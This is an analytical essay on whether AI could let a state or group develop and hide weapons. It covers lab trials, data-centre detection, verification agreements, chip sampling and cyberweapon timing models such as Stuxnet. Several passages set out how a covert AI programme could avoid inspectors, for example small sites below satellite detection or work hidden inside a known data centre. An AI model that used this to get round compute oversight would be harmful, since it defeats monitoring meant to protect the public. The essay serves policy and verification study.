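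Some delays in weapons development come from institutions, and others come from the physical work. Competitive tendering, budget cycles and safety reviews take years in peacetime, but a frightened government can skip most of them. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years because the United States was willing to build enormous factories before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. But a government order cannot make uranium enrichment go faster or concrete set sooner. AI could shorten physical delays indirectly, by finding designs that use ordinary commercial parts or by getting more out of existing factories. Fearon and Scharre's argument is therefore stronger for weapons that need a new industry than for weapons a state can make with equipment it already owns.

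Slow production delays the attacker, but the same bottlenecks can delay the defender if the defence also requires new equipment. The attacker gains most when its weapon needs no factory but the defence has to reach millions of users, which is close to the case in cryptography.

### Software, biology and physical weapons

How much AI shortens the work depends above all on the kind of weapon:

| Stage | Malicious software | Biological weapons | New physical weapons |
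|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AI already finds flaws that people missed | AI suggests ideas, but laboratories must confirm them | AI models effects, but experiments must confirm them |
| Design | AI can write most of the code | AI gives expert advice | AI writes control software and runs simulations |
| Testing | Quick on a copy of the target, if the attacker has one | Living things grow at their own pace | Trials take time and often fail |
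| Production | Copying costs almost nothing | Needs skilled hands more than large factories | Needs materials, machines and workers |
| Deployment | Over networks, though getting in can take months | Hard to control after release | Needs transport, crews and training |

For software, premise 3 is largely true already. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says expertise is almost the only limit on developing cyberweapons, and AI supplies it. The paper expects attackers to have the most success against old systems that owners rarely update but cannot do without. The British government is worried about the same systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. Testing can still slow an attacker, because a power station's control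 system may differ from any copy the attacker can practise on.

AI's effect on biological weapons development is harder to judge. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that lack of expertise is the main obstacle here too, since even some private groups could afford a laboratory. Its main example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but whose attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were working with. The sarin it released in Tokyo was impure, which reduced the number of deaths. According to the essay, technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

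The most direct test of whether AI can supply the missing skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. One plausible explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong, neither of which is easy to learn from text. The result counts against the essay's claim that AI could simply have filled the gaps in Aum Shinrikyo's knowledge.

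The trial is limited evidence about the present because its models were more than a year old by December 2026. Its participants were beginners, so it indicates little about what AI does for trained biologists, whom any state programme would employ. AI may also have had a real effect even though the result was not statistically significant. If, for illustration, the trial had two equal groups and half of the unaided group succeeded, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 72% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, which could still matter if thousands of people tried.

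Even experts with excellent AI would have trouble testing a new pathogen. They could not be sure how it would spread among people without releasing it, and a release would end the secrecy and perhaps infect their own population. This is a serious problem for a government that wants a controlled weapon. It would deter a group bent on mass killing much less, because that group does not need to know in advance how far the disease will spread.

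The premise that AI speeds up weapons development is weakest for new physical weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that even with free technical advice, a nuclear programme would still face the costs of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. Governments restrict them mainly by controlling a list of ingredients, and the essay warns that AI could find ways around the list, though an attacker would still have to make and handle the chemicals.

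New software for existing weapons is an important exception. The essay describes drones that depend on satellite signals or human pilots, which makes them vulnerable to jamming, and predicts that AI navigation could let them find moving targets on their own. A state that already owned 100,000 suitable drones could install such software without building anything, though it would still need some test flights. Better analysis of existing satellite images, which could expose a rival's mobile missile launchers, would also need no new hardware. For a state with a large arsenal, new software is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. The Yemen group's failed test is weak evidence about how well this would work, because that group was trying to build the rocket as well as the software.

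## Whether an AI weapons programme can be kept secret

Premise 4 is that the work can stay hidden until the weapon is ready. A holder of advanced AI might want to hide a large training site, a strong unreleased model, or weapons research in a known data centre. The training site is the hardest to hide, because it is a huge building that uses as much electricity as a city. An unreleased model is only a file, so outsiders depend on people and documents to learn about it. The weapons research is the easiest to hide, because the building and the chips already have an innocent explanation.

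### Large training sites

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, and the chillers that remove it are big enough to see from space. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, names this cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's computing power. Its map includes Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which has cost $18 billion so far and uses 691 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI works from public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

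Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare sites by computing power, measured in multiples of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
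| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The 10 MW threshold comes from that one study. They also warn that nobody can rule out a data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if its owner tries to hide it, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

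Electricity use is another clue to a secret programme. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which analysts could notice by studying the power grid, although a state might be able to generate that much power itself.

Chip sales leave records because very few companies can make advanced chips or their memory. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But investigators would also need to know where the chips are, and the sites on Epoch AI's map hold only 15% of them. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, as Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025,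 with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

People can also reveal a secret project. In May 2026 the press reported a secret US plan to spend $9 billion on AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies (OECD, *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). The companies involved declined to comment because the work is classified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The public therefore learned about the planned purchase but little about how the agencies would use the chips. One leak is little evidence of how often such plans leak, since nobody can count the ones that stayed secret.

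*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important. If so, defectors like those who exposed Biopreparat would matter at least as much as satellites for detecting a secret weapons programme.

### How long the secret has to last

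*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state probably cannot keep a superintelligence project secret because of its scale. Rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. In a footnote, the paper accepts that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

Researchers have made some progress on spreading training across several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed between sites by a factor of about a hundred for models with billions of parameters, though today's leading models are much larger. Clark points out that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres. MIRI, a research institute that advocates an international AI pause, replies in *Catching illicit distributed training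 operations during an AI pause* that a group evading a pause in this way would be very unlikely to keep it secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) supports this view, noting that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices. Spreading the chips across less conspicuous buildings therefore increases the number of people who could reveal the programme.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario Plan A, the United States and China agree to locate and jointly monitor all AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

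According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The team had different intuitions about covert projects and still considers its estimates very uncertain. It would worry much more about such projects if the deal began when AI was already doing most AI research.

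These estimates are more reassuring about an intelligence explosion than about weapons. The hidden share is small only because the scenario's world has so many chips, but 1.5 million H100-equivalents is about seven and a half times what Epoch AI estimates for Google's large data centre in Omaha in September 2026. A state that already had a strong model could use a small part of this hidden compute to run many copies of the model on weapons problems. The estimates also assume an agreement that does not exist, and they cover how much compute a state could hide, while the timing model depends on how many months the state could hide it.

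The case against *The Manhattan Trap* is that a programme might need only a few months of secrecy, so it is a weak answer to say that rivals would find out eventually. In the 30-day example, the attacker wins if it hides its work for more than five days. In Gan's model of a pause, inspectors who take ten months to find a breach are already too slow after the first year. At the pace METR's estimate implies, six months of concealment would hide progress that would take about ten months unaided.

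A large new site would be hard to keep secret for even a few months. Building one takes many months, and satellites pass overhead repeatedly during that time, so rivals may well find it before the chips are switched on. *The Manhattan Trap* is more convincing than its critics on this point. But it also claims that China would probably realise when the United States was close to superintelligence, and satellite images can't establish that because they indicate a project's size rather than its progress.

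### Unreleased models

Outsiders may know little about a rival's AI models. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones at an apparently lower cost. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this surprised many national security officials and researchers. They found out because DeepSeek published the model, and a developer that kept such a model to itself could have left them unaware for longer.

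AI companies used to reveal much more about their models. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published research on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for a return to this openness. Today, even invited evaluators face limits on what they can publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

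Laws require developers to disclose only some of their AI work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose models on the European market, but exempts systems built only for military purposes. These rules may help a government learn about a company in its own jurisdiction, but not about a foreign military laboratory.

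The United States relies on voluntary commitments at federal level. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

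Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even a thorough audit would mainly help the company and perhaps its government, since a foreign rival has little reason to trust an auditor chosen and paid by an American company. Still, giving auditors good access would increase the number of people who might notice a secret weapons project inside a company.

Rivals may learn more by spying. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* recounts the report's claim that intellectual property was stolen in an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre. The claim relies on accounts from national security officials and data centre operators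 whom the report does not name. One theft, even if it happened as described, would not prove that spies are inside every company.

If the claim is true, China may know about American models that the American public has never heard of, much as Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project before Truman did. The United States may know less about Chinese laboratories, judging by its surprise at DeepSeek. Threats to sabotage a dangerous project also depend on this kind of knowledge.

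### The dispute over a yardstick

Even a company that wanted to tell its rivals how capable its models are would need a common measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model gave probability p to each word fragment that actually came next, its loss is the average of −log p, and its perplexity is

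e^loss

when the logarithm is natural. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower is better.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from Pachocki's essay. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits and to cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone.

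Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan fears that a limit based on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable.

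Kaplan's objection is strong. If two models with the same loss can differ so much in ability, a rival that saw only the loss could badly underestimate the stronger one. A shared test would make the numbers comparable, but outsiders would still need access to the model to check them. Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, though none of these measures would reveal a model whose existence the developer denied.

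Publishing the figures was still useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of disclosure shortens the time before a rival notices a secret sprint. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that the figures also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Disclosure works only between developers willing to disclose, and someone planning a surprise attack would not be.

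### Weapons research in a known data centre

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre's hardware without knowing what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's computing power at 199,000 H100-equivalents and its electricity use at 237 MW, and lists the types of chip. It names Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as speculative. If researchers are unsure which part of a company uses a data centre, they have little chance of telling from outside whether a few of its chips are being used for work on medicines or on pathogens.

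A weapons project might need only a small fraction of such a site. One per cent of Omaha's capacity would be about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A separate building with that much capacity would already be hard to recognise from a satellite, and inside a known data centre the project would be one job among many. Using an existing site would also mean that nobody had to build anything, buy chips or account for a new electricity bill.

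A weapons programme is easiest to keep secret for someone who controls both the chips and the model. A customer who rents access to a model has to avoid detection by the company that runs it. Anthropic, for instance, detected the missile developers in Yemen. A state that runs a model on its own computers has no outside company watching its requests. The main risk is that its own staff will reveal the programme, and fewer people need to know about it if AI does most of the research.

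This supports premise 4 for malicious software, which a team can write and test on computers inside one building. With physical weapons, a state can hide only the early stages. A missile still needs test flights, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so rivals can look for the test range or the factory even if they miss the design work. New software for drones that a state already owns would be easier to hide than a new physical weapon.

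### What inspectors could verify

Several groups have worked out how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats hidden data centres separately from undeclared uses of known ones, because they call for different methods. Inspectors can search for a hidden site with satellites and suppliers' records, but they have to know what the chips are doing to find an undeclared use.

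Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to build the checks into AI chips, using an extra processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Rival countries would have to trust that processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design it together, or that each bloc supply its own version of the critical parts so that neither depends on the other's honesty.

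Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, and someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If only one chip is compromised, the chance of detecting it falls to 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised chip may be enough to extract a powerful model from the system. Sampling therefore protects better against a large illicit training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model.

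Most proposed agreements would forbid training above a set amount of computing power or require permission for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research while leaving people free to use current AI. The agreement would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A group of that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and declarations to find existing chips. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them.

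Such an agreement could keep a state from training a stronger model in secret without stopping it from using a permitted model to design weapons. A record of how much computing a data centre did does not show what the computing was for. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work to confirm that the operator described it honestly. But a language model runs the same program whether someone asks it about a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would have to read the questions and answers to tell which it was.

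### Inspection that reveals too much

Governments have good reason to refuse that kind of access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states keep paying for arms races when a treaty could save both sides so much money. As *The Manhattan Trap* presents their answer, inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Inspectors who check that an army lacks one weapon may learn which others it has and where it keeps them. If the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals more than a state can safely allow, no treaty is possible, even if both sides want one.

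Military data centres are hard to inspect. Records that could prove the absence of weapons research might also contain plans for defending ports or a list of flaws in the country's own networks, which a rival could use to attack. The state may therefore prefer to withhold the records and be suspected of cheating.

*The Manhattan Trap* is still optimistic about arms control for superintelligence. It draws on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. A superintelligence project fits that description fairly well, because satellites can see the enormous data centres and the finished system is not yet in use anywhere. Keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military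 AI would limit what inspectors could learn by accident. Ordinary AI fails both tests, and the paper expects arms control to fail for AI in general, which would include weapons research with ordinary models.

The paper also argues that verification need not be perfect, because the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. Giving it to the state that races fits the paper's description. If p is the chance that the other side is holding back, a state should hold back too when

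10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Weak verification could easily provide that much confidence.

But the result depends on how bad it is for a state to hold back when its rival doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so the state that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, the state needs to be at least 72% sure that its rival will hold back too. Inspectors would therefore have to provide more certainty under the same assumption that makes the race so dangerous.

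An AI auditor might get around Coe and Vaynman's problem by examining everything inside a data centre and telling the other side only whether it had found a violation. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a company called Tinfoil expresses interest in developing such privacy-preserving audits, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology the plan needs would take one or two years to prepare. Both governments would have to trust the auditor with their secrets. The auditor would also have to recognise research on a weapon that nobody had seen before, the case that matters most for a surprise attack.

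### When hiding improves faster than detection

The balance between hiding a weapons programme and detecting it changes as technology develops. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models this for states that secretly seek nuclear weapons, using an index of evasion against detection. In some of its simulations, AI improves the technologies that proliferators use slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Detection improves in steps, for instance when a new generation of sensors comes into service.

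Suppose, as a simplified example, that hiding improves by one point every year and detection improves by three points every third year. They keep pace over time, but the proliferator is three points ahead just before each detection upgrade. A programme that begins right after an upgrade has three years of growing advantage, and could finish before the next upgrade if it needs less time than that. Faster research makes this more likely. If AI speeds up hiding more than it speeds up buying sensors and negotiating inspection rights, the advantage also grows from one upgrade to the next.

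Unlike the static estimates for data centres, the model accounts for change over time, since a site that investigators would find today might escape them in two years. However, the model's curves come from assumed scenarios, not from records of how quickly inspectors have found real programmes. AI can also help investigators detect programmes, for instance by searching satellite images and trade records.

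The paper concludes that detection may no longer be enough, and that governments may also have to control the technologies that help proliferators. The argument is even stronger for malicious software, because inspectors have less to search for than in a secret nuclear programme, which needs uranium and enrichment plants.

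## When the holder of a secret weapon uses it, hides it or reveals it

Premise 5 says that someone has reason to use a secret weapon. Having a weapon that works is not enough to establish this, because the holder could also save it for a better occasion or tell others about it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using a cyberweapon now and keeping it. A more important occasion may come along, but the target may find and repair the weakness it exploits before then.

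### How high the stakes must be

Each year the holder sees how much is at stake, s. In a war with the target s is high, and in an ordinary year of peace it is low. The holder knows how often each level occurs, but not when. It chooses a threshold T and uses the weapon whenever s is at least T. The weapon's value is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

- V is what the weapon is worth to its holder, counting possible later uses.
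- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold.
- G(T) is the average gain from using the weapon when they do. If the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6 and T is 5, G(T) is 5.5.
- w is the discount rate, the value today of a gain of 1 next year.
- S is stealth, the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if the holder keeps it back.

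V appears on both sides because a weapon that survives the year is worth as much as before. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest. The reasoning is easier to follow for a single year. Using the weapon brings s now and leaves a future value of wSV, while keeping it leaves wPV. The holder should therefore use it when

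s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value that the holder gives up by using the weapon. If persistence is low, the holder gives up little, since the weapon will probably stop working anyway. High stealth also favours early use, because the weapon is likely to survive it. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's tables, where using the weapon halves its chance of survival, the best threshold rises from 1 when persistence is 10% to 4 when it is 100%.

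The holder of a secret weapon gains most from waiting when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest, and gains nothing from it when the stakes are always the same. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the stakes may be constant for a terrorist organisation bent on causing harm. Such a group would use a new weapon at once, while a government might save the same weapon for a war that never happens.

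### Stuxnet and rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm used four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. If it needed all four and each had a 90% chance of lasting a year (a hypothetical figure), the worm would have only a 66% chance of lasting that long. Its stealth was good. It damaged centrifuges with short bursts of speed, hid the changes from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards.

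Under the model, the weapon should therefore have been used immediately, as it apparently was. This is only weak support for the model, because persistence, stealth and stakes all favoured immediate use, and Axelrod and Iliev estimated them after the event. The attack probably delayed Iran by about six months. It also broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by software, and the worm's escape alerted the owners of similar control systems elsewhere.

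A non-cyber case fits less well. In 2010, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then began investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this threat for something more important. They may have underestimated how well the threat would work after being used, since Chinese export restrictions in 2025 still halted production at some foreign carmakers.

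### An example with more rivals

This example is not from Axelrod and Iliev's paper. The stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and S is 0.2. Each rival has an independent 5% chance per year of finding the weakness and closing it, so persistence with n rivals is 0.95^n.

| Rivals | Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the weapon | Chance of use each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
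| 1 | 95% | 4 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 3 | 4.6 | 67% |
| 20 | 36% | 1 | 4.3 | 100% |

With one rival, using the weapon means losing 0.9 × 0.75 × 5.2, or about 3.5, in future value, so the holder waits for stakes of at least 4. With twenty rivals, the loss is only about 0.6, so the weapon is worth using on even the least important occasion.

The pattern is the same if the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which makes great crises matter much more. With one rival or five, the holder waits for stakes of at least 16, but with twenty it attacks whenever the stakes are above 1.

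The 5% figure covers only rivals that find the weakness and close it. A rival that finds it and keeps it for its own attacks does not stop the weapon from working. The rivals' chances are also unlikely to be independent. If all twenty search with similar AI models, they may all miss the same weakness, and the chance that the weapon keeps working would be higher than 36%.

A weapon that could win control of the world is a special case because its prize is much the same every year, so the main reason to wait is to improve the weapon. Suppose it would succeed 60% of the time today and 80% after another year of work. With the same discount rate, waiting is worth 0.9 × P × 0.8, which is more than 0.6 only if persistence (P) is above 83%. At 5% per rival, the holder does better to wait if it has up to three rivals and to attack now if it has four or more. Having more rivals could therefore push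 the holder to use the weapon before it is ready, which would make both an attack and a failed attack more likely.

### How long AI lets a weakness last

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that persistence was often close to 1. Over three years, other people had independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would lower persistence and lead to earlier use. AI has since greatly increased the amount of searching.

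Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were already finding the same flaws within the embargo period, the weeks in which developers prepare a repair before announcing it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third of valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

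*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller overlap when seven AI models searched the core of Windows without access to its source code. In the main comparison, the models found 70 distinct unrepaired flaws, of which only 16 were found by more than one model. Often when only one model found a flaw, another had inspected the same code and reported nothing. Each model made only one attempt per target, so longer searches might overlap more.

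But a weakness can disappear even if no rival AI finds it. The models in this test searched a version of Windows from December 2025, and Kim and colleagues then tried each attack on the September 2026 version. Only 10 of the 64 most serious findings still worked, compared with 110 of all 248. These totals count a flaw once for each model that found it, which probably understates the share that still worked, since flaws that several models find are likely to be the easy ones. Even so, an attacker who had saved these flaws since December would have lost most of the most serious ones.

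Low persistence gives an attacker less reason to strike early if it can easily replace the weapons it loses. A government whose AI finds new flaws every week can let old ones expire unused while it waits for a crisis. The pressure to use a weapon or lose it is strongest when its holder could not repeat the discovery behind it.

### Retaliation and other losses

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev never properly define the stakes, and that politicians in a polarised country may treat every situation as high-stakes. Axelrod and Iliev's model also draws each year's stakes independently, although one year's crisis usually grows out of the last. Above all, the model has no explicit term for losses after an attack, such as the damage to relations with Germany when the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone became public. Paulson and Griffin warn that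 the model may therefore encourage governments to use cyberweapons "early and often".

Their own model leaves out the stakes and gives the weapon a gain and a loss that can change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the holder should either attack at once or never attack. If the gain rises and falls at random, waiting can be better. They apply the model to Stuxnet, using figures they chose to match Axelrod and Iliev's description. Immediate use is always best when the gain changes little from one period to the next, but only about 35% of the time when it changes a lot.

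Including losses is a clear improvement, but the new formula wrongly multiplies only the gain from the first period of use by the chance that the weapon survived the wait, and counts all later gains and losses in full. This may be why persistence makes little difference in the example of Chinese espionage.

The original model can also include losses from retaliation. Suppose that each use of the weapon brings an expected loss of 3, on the same scale as the stakes. In the example with stakes from 1 to 6, the best thresholds rise from 4, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 4. With twenty rivals, the holder no longer attacks at the first opportunity, although persistence is as low as before. If the expected loss is above 6, it never attacks. So low persistence makes a holder attack sooner only if the stakes outweigh the expected loss from retaliation, and a holder that expects to remain anonymous has much less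 reason to fear retaliation.

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model is one-sided. The target can repair the weakness but cannot attack, so the model leaves out a rival's choice to strike first. It also leaves out the holder's choice to reveal the weapon.

### Why deterrence needs disclosure

A threat deters only people who know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but an American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have told the Americans about it. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the film's machine, unlike many cyberweapons, would still have worked if everyone had known about it.

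The same problem arises for an AI weapon. To coerce rivals, the holder has to convince them that the weapon exists, and they can then start work on a defence. If the holder stays silent to preserve surprise, the weapon gives it no bargaining power until it attacks. When both sides hide their best weapons, each may overestimate its chances in a war.

In a podcast by the journal International Security (2021), Austin Long explained how he and Brendan Green think governments should choose. It depends on whether the holder has other ways to do the same job, and on how easily the rival could fix the weakness:

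| | Rival can fix it easily | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| **No substitute** | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| **Several substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

In the 1960s the United States kept its methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines secret, because it had no comparable source of warning and expected the Soviet Union to adapt quickly if it learned of them. The spy John Walker gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy switched to longer-range missiles that its submarines could fire from protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of its tracking ability. This time its admirals discussed it openly, because they believed the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines and hoped to persuade Soviet leaders that competing was hopeless.

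Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, because in a major war a government will use the weapon, and in a crisis a rival may back down, repair the weakness the weapon exploits and return to the dispute two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes more uses for disclosure in a crisis, for instance to replace military action or reduce the risks of brinkmanship. Long's objection to disclosure in a crisis is strongest when the weakness is in software, which a rival can often repair within days.

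A holder could try to get both benefits by demonstrating what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that they worked but fed Soviet spies false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

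AI may make it much harder to reveal a software weapon only in part. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found a way to exploit it. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, a government that announces it can disable a particular missile system shows its rival where to search with AI.

### The radar-jamming foil

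An enemy who learns about a weapon can also copy it. Fear of this delayed Britain's use of "Window" during the Second World War. Window was strips of metal-coated paper that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* (1950) that secret trials succeeded in 1942. Bomber crews wanted the strips at once, but Britain's fighter commanders wanted to keep them secret until scientists had found a way to counter them, because German bombers could use them against British radar.

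Churchill called a meeting on 22 June 1943. His advisers expected Window to cut British bomber losses by more than a third, and Germany by then had fewer bombers with which to exploit the idea. They agreed to use Window as soon as German copying could no longer affect the invasion of Sicily, and gave the highest priority to countermeasures at home. The RAF first dropped it over Hamburg on 24 July. For some months, RAF bomber losses fell to nearly half their previous level.

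Germany had already thought of the same device, so Britain and Germany were each hiding it from a country that already knew of it. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had ordered his staff never to mention it, for fear that Britain would find out.

The strips had stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, because they would keep working after the Germans had seen them. Britain still had good reason to wait, because the Germans could copy the strips and use them against Britain, a loss that the stealth term does not capture. The case for waiting weakened when Germany had less to gain from copying them and Britain was better prepared if it did. Churchill thought the timing about right, though he had made the decision himself and admitted that others disagreed.

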